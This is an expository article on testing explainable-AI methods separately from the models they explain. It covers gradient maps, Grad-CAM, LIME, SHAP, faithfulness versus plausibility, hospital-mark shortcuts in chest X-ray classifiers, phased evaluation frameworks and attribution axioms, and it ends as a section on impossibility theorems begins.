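# Evaluating explainable AI methods in phases, separately from the model they explain

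## Why an explanation needs its own test

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a trained model gave a particular output. It is needed because many of the most accurate models, neural networks in particular, store what they have learned in millions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. A network that screens chest X-rays for pneumonia may have about seven million of them. Researchers have therefore written separate software that examines the model and produces an explanation, usually a heatmap over an image or a short list of the factors that most affected the output. This software has its own rules and approximations, so its explanation can be wrong even when the model's output is right.

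A model is a function f that turns an input x (the pixels of an X-ray) into an output f(x) (a score for pneumonia). An explanation method φ takes a trained model and an input and returns an explanation, e = φ(f, x), of why the model gave its output. The methods below all return a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap over its pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such methods in much the same notation, and its central claim is that every φ relies on assumptions. For instance, many methods need a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent, and f does not provide one.

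### Four common recipes

The plain gradient map goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). It measures how sensitive the score for a class is to a very small change in each pixel. The software computes the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass through the network, then drops the signs and displays larger values as brighter pixels.

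Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at a coarser resolution. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last convolutional layer and weights each grid Aₖ by αₖ, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero: map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ). Finally, it stretches this map, which may be only 14 by 14 cells, over the full image.

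LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how the software cuts an image into patches, greys out random selections of them and records the model's score each time. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the altered images closest to the original. The patches with the largest coefficients make up the explanation.

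SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average prediction, reveal the input's features one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected prediction. A feature's share is its average change over every possible order of revealing the features, and the shares add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that input, f(x), and the average prediction. The number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so practical versions estimate the shares.

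Each method summarizes the model by a fixed rule, and that rule can miss something the model relies on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give a simple example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A network with one input computes f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), so its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map assigns no importance to the only input, even though moving that input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. LIME can fail for a different reason. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no choice of patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. In both cases the explanation fails even though the model may be working as intended.

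### Three separate questions

A radiologist who sees a prediction with a heatmap beside it can ask three questions. The first is whether the prediction is correct, which depends on f and the patient, and a confirmed diagnosis settles it. The second is whether the heatmap reflects the model, which depends on e and f but not on the patient's condition. Faithfulness, which many sources call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. The third is whether the heatmap looks right, which depends on e and the person reading it. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a person expects to see, whatever the model does.

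Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. They found that many papers did not specify which of the two they were evaluating, and that some mixed them up. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, still treat faithfulness as a relation between explanation and model, and they observe that a clinician needs it when using an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence.

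Plausibility is also a poor guide to whether the prediction is correct. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested this on two networks trained on X-rays from one American hospital, using 303,768 decisions per network from that hospital and sites in California and Hanoi. The study computed how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest, a rough measure of anatomical plausibility, and tested whether this number separated right from wrong positive findings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Grad-CAM maps for one of the networks scored 0.484 at the training hospital and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's own confidence scored higher at both, with 0.646 and 0.685. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector built on confidence never improved its score by more than 0.011, so a plausible map added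 almost nothing to what a reader could learn about errors from confidence alone.

### The lung and the hospital mark

A classifier that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia may have learned what an infected lung looks like, or it may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The shortcut could be a mark that one hospital stamps on its films, if that hospital treats far more pneumonia than the others.

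Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report a real case close to this supposition in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained to identify the source hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. A pneumonia network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them, but only 0.815 on images from the third hospital system, in Indiana. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one.) A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861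 on the pooled data from the first two, so a good part of the network's 0.931 probably came from identifying the hospital.

Now add a saliency map that highlights either the lung or the mark. There are four combinations.

| | The map highlights the lung | The map highlights the mark |
|---|---|---|
| **The model relies on the lung** | Faithful and plausible. The reader trusts a sound model. | Unfaithful and implausible. The reader may throw out a sound model. |
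| **The model relies on the mark** | Unfaithful and plausible. The reader trusts a model that will fail elsewhere. | Faithful and implausible. The map gives a true warning. |

The more dangerous error is a map that highlights the lung when the model uses the mark. The map matches what the radiologist hoped to see, so it prompts no investigation, and the model appears to have a medical justification that it lacks. A false alarm, in which the map highlights the mark although the model is sound, wastes time but at least leads somebody to investigate.

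Looking more closely at the map cannot help either. The reader sees e but not what f relies on, and e is the same picture in both left-hand cells of the table. To tell those cells apart, somebody has to change the model or the input, for instance by adding the mark to films from other hospitals and checking whether the score jumps.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment of this kind in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and for some networks they pasted a hospital tag onto every training image from children before puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to clean images from other age groups switched the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. When they showed tagged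 images to the normal networks, all four attribution methods they tested still gave weight to the tag, which is the false alarm in the upper right of the table. These maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. Maps for networks that did rely on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so false and true alarms can have similar scores.

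Explanation methods can also miss a shortcut. When the shortcut was a blurred background, which is hard to notice, none of the methods indicated it reliably. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers using explanations. Participants who had not heard about a possible shortcut did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any of the methods.

Real images are messier than the table because clues to an image's source can appear in many places. Zech and colleagues found that their network for identifying hospitals did not need the token, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify the source. Differences in scanners or image processing probably leave traces all over the film, including the lungs. Even a faithful saliency map shows only which regions the model used, and the reader has to infer why. The map could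 therefore correctly highlight the lung without showing that the model was detecting the scanner's traces there.

### The argument for separate testing

A model's accuracy does not measure whether its explanations are faithful. Accuracy compares the predictions of the model f with the true labels, and the explanation e plays no part in the calculation. If Grad-CAM were replaced with a program that draws the same lung-shaped glow on every film, the classifier's AUC would not change. High accuracy also does not establish that the model has learned to recognize disease. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined systems that appeared to detect COVID-19 accurately and found that they relied on confounding features. It concluded that even a test on outside data cannot guarantee that a system relies on signs of the disease itself.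 The paper used explanation methods to find this problem, which shows that these methods can be useful when they work.

An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented text classifier whose heatmap highlights random meaningful words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps, and their decisions improve, even though the maps are designed to be unrelated to how the model decided. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, note that the pixels people consider relevant in an image may differ from those the model uses, so a map that outlines the object neatly is not necessarily an accurate explanation. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*,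 give the same warning about breast MRI, where a convincing map may mislead the clinician.

An attribution map can look wrong because the model relies on the wrong thing or because the explanation method misrepresents a model that relies on the right thing. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it is hard to separate a model's misbehaviour from that of an attribution method. Every empirical test they could think of had this problem, and altering the data to run a test introduced artefacts. A map can also look wrong because the reader's expectation is mistaken. In one of their pictures, of a cabbage butterfly, the map also highlights the leaf, which may be good evidence for a butterfly.

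In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with the other. Radiologists who marked a single point themselves hit the area 88.8% of the time. The hit rate alone can't show whether the networks rely on the wrong areas or Grad-CAM misrepresents the areas they use. On the network with the lower rate, Grad-CAM also agreed poorly with LIME and SHAP, which hints that Grad-CAM may be at fault, and the researchers stopped treating it as their reference there.

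If neither testing the model nor looking at the output tests the explanation method, the method needs its own test. This conclusion holds wherever people use an explanation as evidence about the model, but it is weaker where an explanation only has to help somebody finish a task, as Jacovi and Goldberg's invented heatmap does.

Faithfulness is hard to test in practice because nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly. Researchers measure it through proxies instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem for this reason. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three well-known proxies can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Jacovi and Goldberg propose giving up the search for a perfectly faithful explanation, because any summary loses information, and asking how faithful a method is for a given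 model, task or kind of input.

### Models that are interpretable by design

The need to test explanations separately may be avoidable, because some models are simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a formula that adds up a few weighted measurements. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for building such models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A readable model doesn't need a second layer of software, which could itself go wrong. Lundberg and Lee, who built one of the most widely used explanation methods, agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

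The objection is right about faithfulness if the reader gets the whole model, because e and f are then the same thing and testing whether they agree would be pointless. But people also call models "interpretable" when only part of the model is visible. Attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word counts at a given step in a language network, were long treated as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on whether they reflect how the network reaches its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat inherent interpretability as a claim that someone must verify, using the same tests as for any other explanation.

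People may misread a transparent model even when its explanation is certain to be faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no reader can understand a linear model with hundreds or thousands of active features, even though every weight can be inspected. A short model can also mislead. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found pneumonia in 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. A pneumonia scorecard could therefore add a point for a ward scan and show that point to the doctor. The explanation would be faithful, but a doctor in a hurry might still mistake the point for a sign of disease. Measuring how often that happens requires a test with doctors.

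## Proposals for testing in phases

There is no standard procedure for testing an explanation method. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 medical-imaging studies from 2019 to 2024, found that standardized protocols were scarce even as more of the field adopted explanation methods. Several groups have proposed testing in a sequence of phases. Most of them put machine-centred tests, which software runs without human participants, before human-centred tests, which measure what people understand, decide or feel when they see the explanation. The proposals differ in what they measure, what counts as a pass and how much the order matters.

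### Three levels of evidence

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed an early division of evaluation into three levels, which later writers still use. The cheapest level involves no participants. The researcher picks a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains, and shows that one method does better on it than another. At the middle level, lay people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an input and its explanation, or working out what would have to change for the model to give a different output. At the most expensive level, experts do their real work, such as diagnosing patients, and the researcher compares the software's explanations with ones that other people have written.

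Doshi-Velez and Kim meant these levels as a way to match evidence to claims, not as phases. Someone who claims only to have produced a shorter list of rules can test without people, but a claim to help doctors needs to be tested with doctors. They also thought that tests without people are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in property, which is nearly the reverse of a machine-first sequence. They made exceptions for immature methods and for cases where a human experiment would be unethical.

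They proposed a large matrix to find out which stand-ins work for which tasks. Its rows would be real tasks, its columns would be methods, and each cell would record how well the method served the task. Software could then look for hidden factors that make tasks alike. They admit that filling the matrix would be expensive, because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

### Designing inwards, testing outwards

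Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2021), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems*, propose an order for the different kinds of test. They divide an explainable system into three nested layers. The outer layer holds the goals of the whole system, the middle layer is the interface, and the inner layer contains the model and the explanation method. A team designs from the outside in, deciding first what users need, then how to show it, and then which algorithm can supply it. It evaluates from the inside out, because an unreliable explanation method distorts the results for the other two layers. For example, if users misunderstand the system and the explanation may be false, the team can't tell whether redesigning the interface would help.

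The inner layer includes one check of whether the model has learned sensible things and another of whether the explanations are faithful. Mohseni and colleagues list these checks side by side, but they use the explanations to debug the model, which only makes sense after the faithfulness check.

Their example is a news website with an assistant that flags fake stories for ordinary readers. Eight university researchers developed it over a year. The team inspected the model's explanations and then removed mislabelled and unrelated articles from the data. It tried three interface designs on small groups before running large online studies. These tests with people exposed faults that the earlier inspection had missed. Readers reacted badly to highlighted keywords that had low scores, so the team changed the cut-off for display. Later, an analysis of what users believed about the assistant revealed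 that unbalanced training data had made the model more confident about fake stories than about true ones. Because this test of the outermost layer had found a fault in the innermost one, the team had to repeat the process.

The example also shows how a display can invalidate an earlier test. To keep the screen simple, the team filtered out features with very low scores, knowing this would make the explanation somewhat less faithful. A faithfulness score computed before such filtering applies to an explanation that readers never see, so the machine-centred test should use the filtered version.

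### XAIHealth

Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues adapted the evaluation half of this design for medicine in *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems for Health* (2025). They tried their framework, XAIHealth, on a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, with Grad-CAM as the explanation method.

Phase 0, the pre-evaluation, begins with a model that already performs adequately. The team selects an explanation method and applies it to the model.

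Phase 1 is the machine-centred analysis. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues regard faithfulness as the most important property to measure here, but they accept only scores that have passed a meta-evaluation, which tests whether a score measures what it claims to. None of the ten scores in an earlier meta-evaluation achieved a perfect result, so they leave faithfulness out for now. They instead measure robustness, meaning how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Their score, the Local Lipschitz Estimate, compares the change in the explanation with the size of the change in the input. They treat 0 as ideal and 1 as the worst value, and they pass a method that scores in the best tenth of that range. They allow this margin because the model itself may react unevenly to small changes, and a perfect explanation method would have to reflect that.

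In Phase 2, the human-centred assessment, specialists see the prediction and the explanation together on a screen and indicate whether they trust them. The score combines their answers with the model's performance, so trust in a correct output counts differently from trust in a wrong one.

The system then goes into operation, and the hospital monitors its long-term effects with oversight from an ethics committee. This is the least developed part of the proposal, and Amengual-Alcover and colleagues leave the detailed monitoring tasks to future work.

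Every phase includes legal and ethical checks from ALTAI, a list of seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an expert group wrote for the European Commission. Phase 0 covers privacy, fairness and effects on society and the environment, phase 1 covers technical robustness and transparency, and phase 2 covers human oversight. All seven requirements apply during operation. Some of these checks are easy to pass. For example, the team counted transparency as satisfied partly because Grad-CAM produces a readable heatmap, which it does regardless of whether the heatmap is faithful.

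If a system fails either main phase, the team returns to phase 0. The team looks for the cause in the model or the explanation method if the machine-centred analysis fails, and considers the interface and the wider system if the human-centred assessment fails. The pneumonia system passed phase 1 but failed phase 2, so it went back to phase 0.

Amengual-Alcover and colleagues justify the order by saying that if an explanation is unfaithful, the user's trust in it becomes irrelevant, "as the prediction itself may be incorrect". This does not follow, because the prediction may still be correct.

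A better argument is that the trust result would be hard to interpret if the heatmap did not reflect the model. If radiologists trust such a heatmap, their trust matters because it may lead them to accept bad advice, but the hospital still doesn't know whether they would trust the model's real grounds, which they have not seen. If they distrust the heatmap, the hospital doesn't know whether to replace the model or only the explanation method. Once the developers correct the method, the heatmaps will change and somebody will have to repeat the study. Mohseni and colleagues had already made the core of this argument when they warned that errors in the inner layer produce misleading results in the outer layers.

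XAIHealth does not yet follow this argument in practice, because its phase 1 tests only robustness. A program that drew the same lung-shaped heatmap on every X-ray, whatever the model did, would get a perfect robustness score. The specialists in phase 2 therefore judged heatmaps that nobody had shown to be faithful to the model.

### Testing the parts separately

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, divide the system into three parts by function. An algorithm extracts an insight from the model, for example that a certain patch of an image raised the score. A display presents the insight as a heatmap, a chart or a sentence. Communication covers how the user receives it and whether they can ask follow-up questions. Any of the three can fail while the others work. The paper compares displays to number systems, since Roman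 and Arabic numerals can express the same quantity but arithmetic is much easier with Arabic ones. It also cites research on decision trees, which are models in the form of a flowchart of questions, in which readers mistook the top question for the most important feature.

They recommend testing explanation methods in phases, as software engineers test programs. A unit test checks one part alone, an integration test checks several parts together, a system test checks the whole application, and an acceptance test checks whether the application meets its users' needs. With LIME, for instance, a unit test could check whether the image patches follow the outlines of the organs. An integration test could check whether the fitted formula predicts the model's scores on new altered copies. A system test would cover the finished heatmap and the screen around it. In the acceptance test, radiologists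 would use the tool on their own cases.

Testing in phases lets researchers trace a failure to a particular part. Sokol and Vogt also expect it to save work. Somebody who invents a new algorithm for a familiar kind of explanation would only need to test the algorithm, while somebody who invents a new display would need a user study. They hope researchers will build up a library of tested parts.

Sokol and Vogt want to spare new algorithms for counterfactual explanations (which state what change to the input would have altered the output) from further user studies, because they say researchers have already tested this kind of explanation thoroughly with people. But they also stress that results with users often do not carry over from one setting to another. If so, a counterfactual that helped loan applicants would still need a trial with radiologists, and the library would reduce the need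 for machine-centred tests more reliably than the need for human-centred ones.

### The FDA researchers' framework

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) sets out a stricter sequence for medical imaging. Its four authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but they don't write on the agency's behalf. The paper orders four criteria: consistency (robustness, in the terms used here), plausibility, fidelity (faithfulness) and usefulness. Software can compute the first three on stored images. Testing usefulness requires clinicians to do a task with and without the explanation, and a useful explanation should make them more accurate or faster.

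The results go on a scorecard. Half of it describes the method, including its intended users, task, known failures and how the developer validated it. The other half lists the scores.

Lago and colleagues demonstrated the first three criteria on computer-generated mammograms, where the position of every lesion is known. They used 150 images, half of them with one lesion. Their detector, a Faster R-CNN network, had trained on images of fatty breasts with lesions of 7 mm radius and reached a perfect AUC of 1 on that type of breast. For the test, they shrank the lesions to 5 mm so that it would make some mistakes. They then compared two explanation methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM. Eigen CAM draws its map from the dominant patterns in the network's internal grids. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network in turn and records how much the prediction changes.

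To test consistency, they varied the radiation dose and rotated the images, then measured how similar the new heatmaps were to the originals. The detector's accuracy stayed stable, but all three similarity measures fluctuated notably. One rotation they illustrate is 50 degrees, far more than a patient would shift during a scan, so a large change in that heatmap is not very worrying.

To assess plausibility, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues measured how much a square around the brightest part of the map overlapped one around the true lesion. Ablation CAM scored significantly higher than Eigen CAM. In their preprint (2025), they attribute this to Eigen CAM's reliance on broad patterns, which may miss something as small as a lesion.

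To test fidelity, Lago and colleagues scrambled layers of the network and, separately, masked the region that each method had marked as most important. Ablation CAM again performed best. Masking its region changed the map and reduced the detector's accuracy, whereas masking Eigen CAM's region left the accuracy largely intact, which suggests the detector did not need what Eigen CAM had highlighted. Lago and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can reduce accuracy for several reasons, so the drop is not conclusive evidence of faithfulness. They did not run the usefulness phase.

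The case study shows that the machine-centred phases are feasible, but it does not test their order. Ablation CAM ranked first on both plausibility and fidelity, so either order would have led to its selection.

### Plausibility or faithfulness first

The order of the tests matters when plausibility and fidelity disagree. Lago and colleagues put plausibility early because an explanation that doesn't match expert judgement may lack meaningful insight, however well it reflects the model. But they also describe a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image. A map that highlights this text is implausible but faithful, and a hospital would need to see it to know that the classifier is flawed. If methods must pass the plausibility test first, the method that produced this map is rejected before its fidelity is tested, while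 a method that highlights the tumour whatever the model does would pass.

Their own advice to evaluate plausibility and fidelity independently is hard to reconcile with the sequence. It would be safer to test faithfulness first and drop plausibility as a pass condition. Once an explanation method passes a good faithfulness test, a low plausibility score is informative because the method is no longer the likely cause.

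Testing plausibility first is reasonable only if researchers have already established that the model relies on the lesion. A map that misses the lesion is then unfaithful, so overlap with the lesion becomes a simple measure of faithfulness. Researchers can establish this reliance with computer-generated mammograms, because the software can produce the same breast with and without a lesion, which isolates the lesion's effect. With ordinary clinical images, they usually don't yet know whether the model relies on the lesion.

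### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Phases | Measures | Pass condition | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Three levels, in no required order: no participants, lay people, experts | Formal stand-ins; simplified tasks; real tasks | None; the evidence should match the claim | Not specified |
| Mohseni and colleagues | Inner algorithm, interface, whole system | Model checks and faithfulness; understanding and satisfaction; trust, reliance and task performance | Requirements that the team sets at the start | Another cycle of design and testing |
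| Amengual-Alcover and colleagues (XAIHealth) | Pre-evaluation, machine-centred, human-centred, operation | Robustness, with faithfulness to follow once a valid score exists; trust; monitoring | Robustness in the best tenth of the scale; no cut-off for trust | Return to pre-evaluation |
| Sokol and Vogt | Single parts, groups of parts, whole system, users' needs | Algorithmic scores for extraction; user studies for presentation and communication | Depends on the setting | The failed test points to a part; no set procedure |
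| Lago and colleagues | Consistency, plausibility, fidelity, usefulness | Similarity of maps; overlap with the lesion; effects of scrambling and masking; clinicians' accuracy or speed | None; each application must justify its own | The method does not go on to the next phase |

The column of pass conditions is the weakest because it contains only one numerical threshold, for robustness, and a bad method cannot fail a phase that has no threshold. Lago and colleagues reasonably supply none, since the tolerable error depends on the task. But a developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the scores can let almost any method pass, so anyone who adopts one of these sequences should set the thresholds beforehand.

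### Does the argument for a sequence hold?

The case for testing by machine first rests on dependency, cost and harm.

The dependency claim is that later results mean little without earlier ones. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend making sure that an explanation is mathematically sound before running user studies. The claim holds when a study is supposed to show that people have learned something about the model, but not when the user only needs to know whether to rely on a particular output, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's invented heatmap.

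Doshi-Velez and Kim's point that people must first validate the stand-in measures seems to reverse the dependency between the phases. This conflict largely disappears because different measures stand for different things. The length of an explanation stands for how easily people understand it, which only people can confirm. Researchers need to validate a faithfulness score on models whose workings they already know, because asking people to judge faithfulness would favour persuasive explanations, a danger that Mohseni and colleagues also raise.

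The dependency argument also assumes that a valid machine-centred test exists. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues found no such test of faithfulness that they were willing to use. Screening methods with an unreliable score could rule out a good one before any user sees it.

The claim about cost is easy to work out. Suppose a team has n candidate methods, a machine-centred test costs m per method and a user study costs h. Studying every method with users costs nh. Testing all of them by machine and passing only k of them on to users costs nm + kh. The filter saves money when

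m/h < 1 − k/n.

If half the candidates fail the machine-centred test, testing in phases saves money as long as that test costs less than half as much as a user study, and it usually costs far less. Sokol and Vogt add that user studies are hard to repeat, whereas software can compute further scores on the same explanations at any time. But the formula does not account for the harm of rejecting the method that would have worked best, and the saving matters little if machine scores do not predict results with people.

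The cost of user studies also doesn't justify delaying them until the machine-centred phase is over. Mohseni and colleagues recommend small, cheap studies at the beginning and large ones later. A few conversations with radiologists may reveal that no heatmap would answer their question, which would make scoring heatmaps unnecessary.

The third claim, that persuasive but false explanations do harm, has some experimental support. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which readers of chest X-rays performed worse when researchers deliberately showed them incorrect computer marks. This evidence is indirect, because the marks were wrong about the patient, which an unfaithful explanation need not be. Mohseni and colleagues describe a more relevant experiment from 1978, in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people complied with a request more readily when it came with a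 reason, even one that conveyed no information.

But a false explanation mostly does harm when the system is in use. In an experiment on old cases, no patient is at risk, and researchers may want to include explanations they know to be empty. Mohseni and colleagues discuss using these as a baseline, since a real explanation that works no better than an empty one adds little. The danger of a false explanation is therefore a strong reason to test faithfulness before deployment, but a weaker one to test it before every experiment.

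### Dependencies without a fixed order

In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) divide the field's problems into defining what an explanation is for, specifying the properties it needs, evaluating it and applying it. They argue that these problems depend on each other logically, but that researchers can start with any of them instead of following a fixed sequence. For example, an application may show that a definition is missing, and a failed evaluation often reflects a badly specified goal.

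The proposals disagree partly because Moshkovitz and colleagues describe how research proceeds, while XAIHealth and the FDA researchers' framework describe how to vet something that already exists. The two views are compatible if one phase's dependence on another limits how people interpret results, not when they collect them. A developer may run a study with radiologists first and test faithfulness afterwards, provided that the test uses the same explanations, but nobody should conclude that the radiologists understand the model until the test supports that conclusion.

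Their more serious objection is to the choice of tests, because robustness, brevity and similar properties are not desirable everywhere. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat the claim that a property matters for a particular task as a hypothesis, which researchers have to confirm with the people who do the task. They suggest that robustness may matter most for a regulator's audit and computing speed for interactive debugging. Even a faithful explanation can be useless. In their example, a saliency map correctly highlights a breast lesion that the radiologist had already found, but does not help with the diagnosis or with what to do next.

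If they are right, evaluators have to decide on the user's task before choosing any machine-centred test. Stumpf and colleagues want a soundness check before user studies, but their position is similar in that they choose different criteria for different uses. For an audit, they list the auditor's actual understanding, faithfulness, stability, the range of cases the explanations cover, and the auditor's reported trust. They leave out the joint performance of person and machine, which is a primary measure when experts use explanations to improve a model.

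The chest X-ray classifier shows why this choice comes first. A radiologist checking one positive finding needs to know whether the hospital's mark influenced that prediction, so the test should measure faithfulness on each film. An auditor who suspects that the model uses such marks needs explanations that cover many films but can tolerate errors on some of them, so the same method could pass one person's test and fail the other's.

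XAIHealth starts with an existing model and explanation method, which is late for this decision. Lago and colleagues record the context of use on their scorecard and use it to set the thresholds, but they keep the same four criteria in the same order for every task. Mohseni and colleagues handle the decision better, because their teams agree on the users' goals before choosing an algorithm and return to those goals in the final evaluation.

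## What can be proved about explanation methods

A proof can settle some questions about an explanation method before anyone tests it on data. A theorem covers every model that meets its assumptions, whereas an experiment covers only the models and images tested. Some theorems establish that a method has a desirable property. Others show that a certain conclusion does not follow from an attribution, however accurately it is computed.

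### Axioms for attribution

Sundararajan and colleagues could not isolate an attribution method's errors by experiment, so they proposed axioms, which are properties that an attribution method should have for every model and every input. Several of these compare the input x with a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. Below, eᵢ is the number the method gives to feature i.

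Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline:

Σ eᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

If a network gives a black image a pneumonia score of 0.1 and an X-ray a score of 0.9, the numbers for the pixels must add up to 0.8.

Sensitivity requires that if x and x′ differ only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then eᵢ ≠ 0. The plain gradient breaks this axiom on the earlier function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is flat at x = 2, so its gradient there is zero.

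Implementation invariance requires that if f(x) = g(x) for every x, then φ(f, x) = φ(g, x) for every x. For example, one network might compute x directly and another might compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation can give different attributions for such a pair. This is a fault if the reader wants to know how the output depends on the input, but an engineer who wants to know how the network computes the output might reasonably expect different answers.

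### How Integrated Gradients meets completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues designed a method called Integrated Gradients to satisfy all three axioms. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that the feature has moved:

eᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Take f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) again, with x = 2 and x′ = 0. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

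Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give the general argument in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. By the chain rule, the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ over all features is the rate at which the output changes as α increases. Adding up that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, f(x) − f(x′). The argument requires the gradient to exist along almost the whole path, so it fails for max(x₁, x₂) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the gradient does not exist at any point.

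### Why the axioms leave a choice

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. A method could split f(x) − f(x′) equally among all the features that differ from the baseline. It would satisfy completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance, yet on an X-ray with a black baseline it would give every non-black pixel the same attribution. A further axiom rules this method out by requiring an attribution of zero for any feature the function does not depend on.

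Sensible methods that satisfy this further axiom can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley rule that SHAP uses gives each feature 1/2, because whichever feature is revealed second raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

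Researchers tried to narrow the choice of explanation method by proving that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable features alike. Others found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replaced the claim with several proofs that each rely on a different set of axioms. The disagreement is now about the axioms, which is why Sarpong and Commey describe choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep.

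The baseline is also a choice, and different baselines can give different attributions that all satisfy completeness. In the one-input example, changing x′ from 0 to 1 lowers the attribution at x = 2 from 1 to 0, because f(1) and f(2) are equal.

### The impossibility theorem

Users usually want to know what would happen if a feature changed, and rarely how a method divides up a total. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) examines whether users can learn this from attributions.

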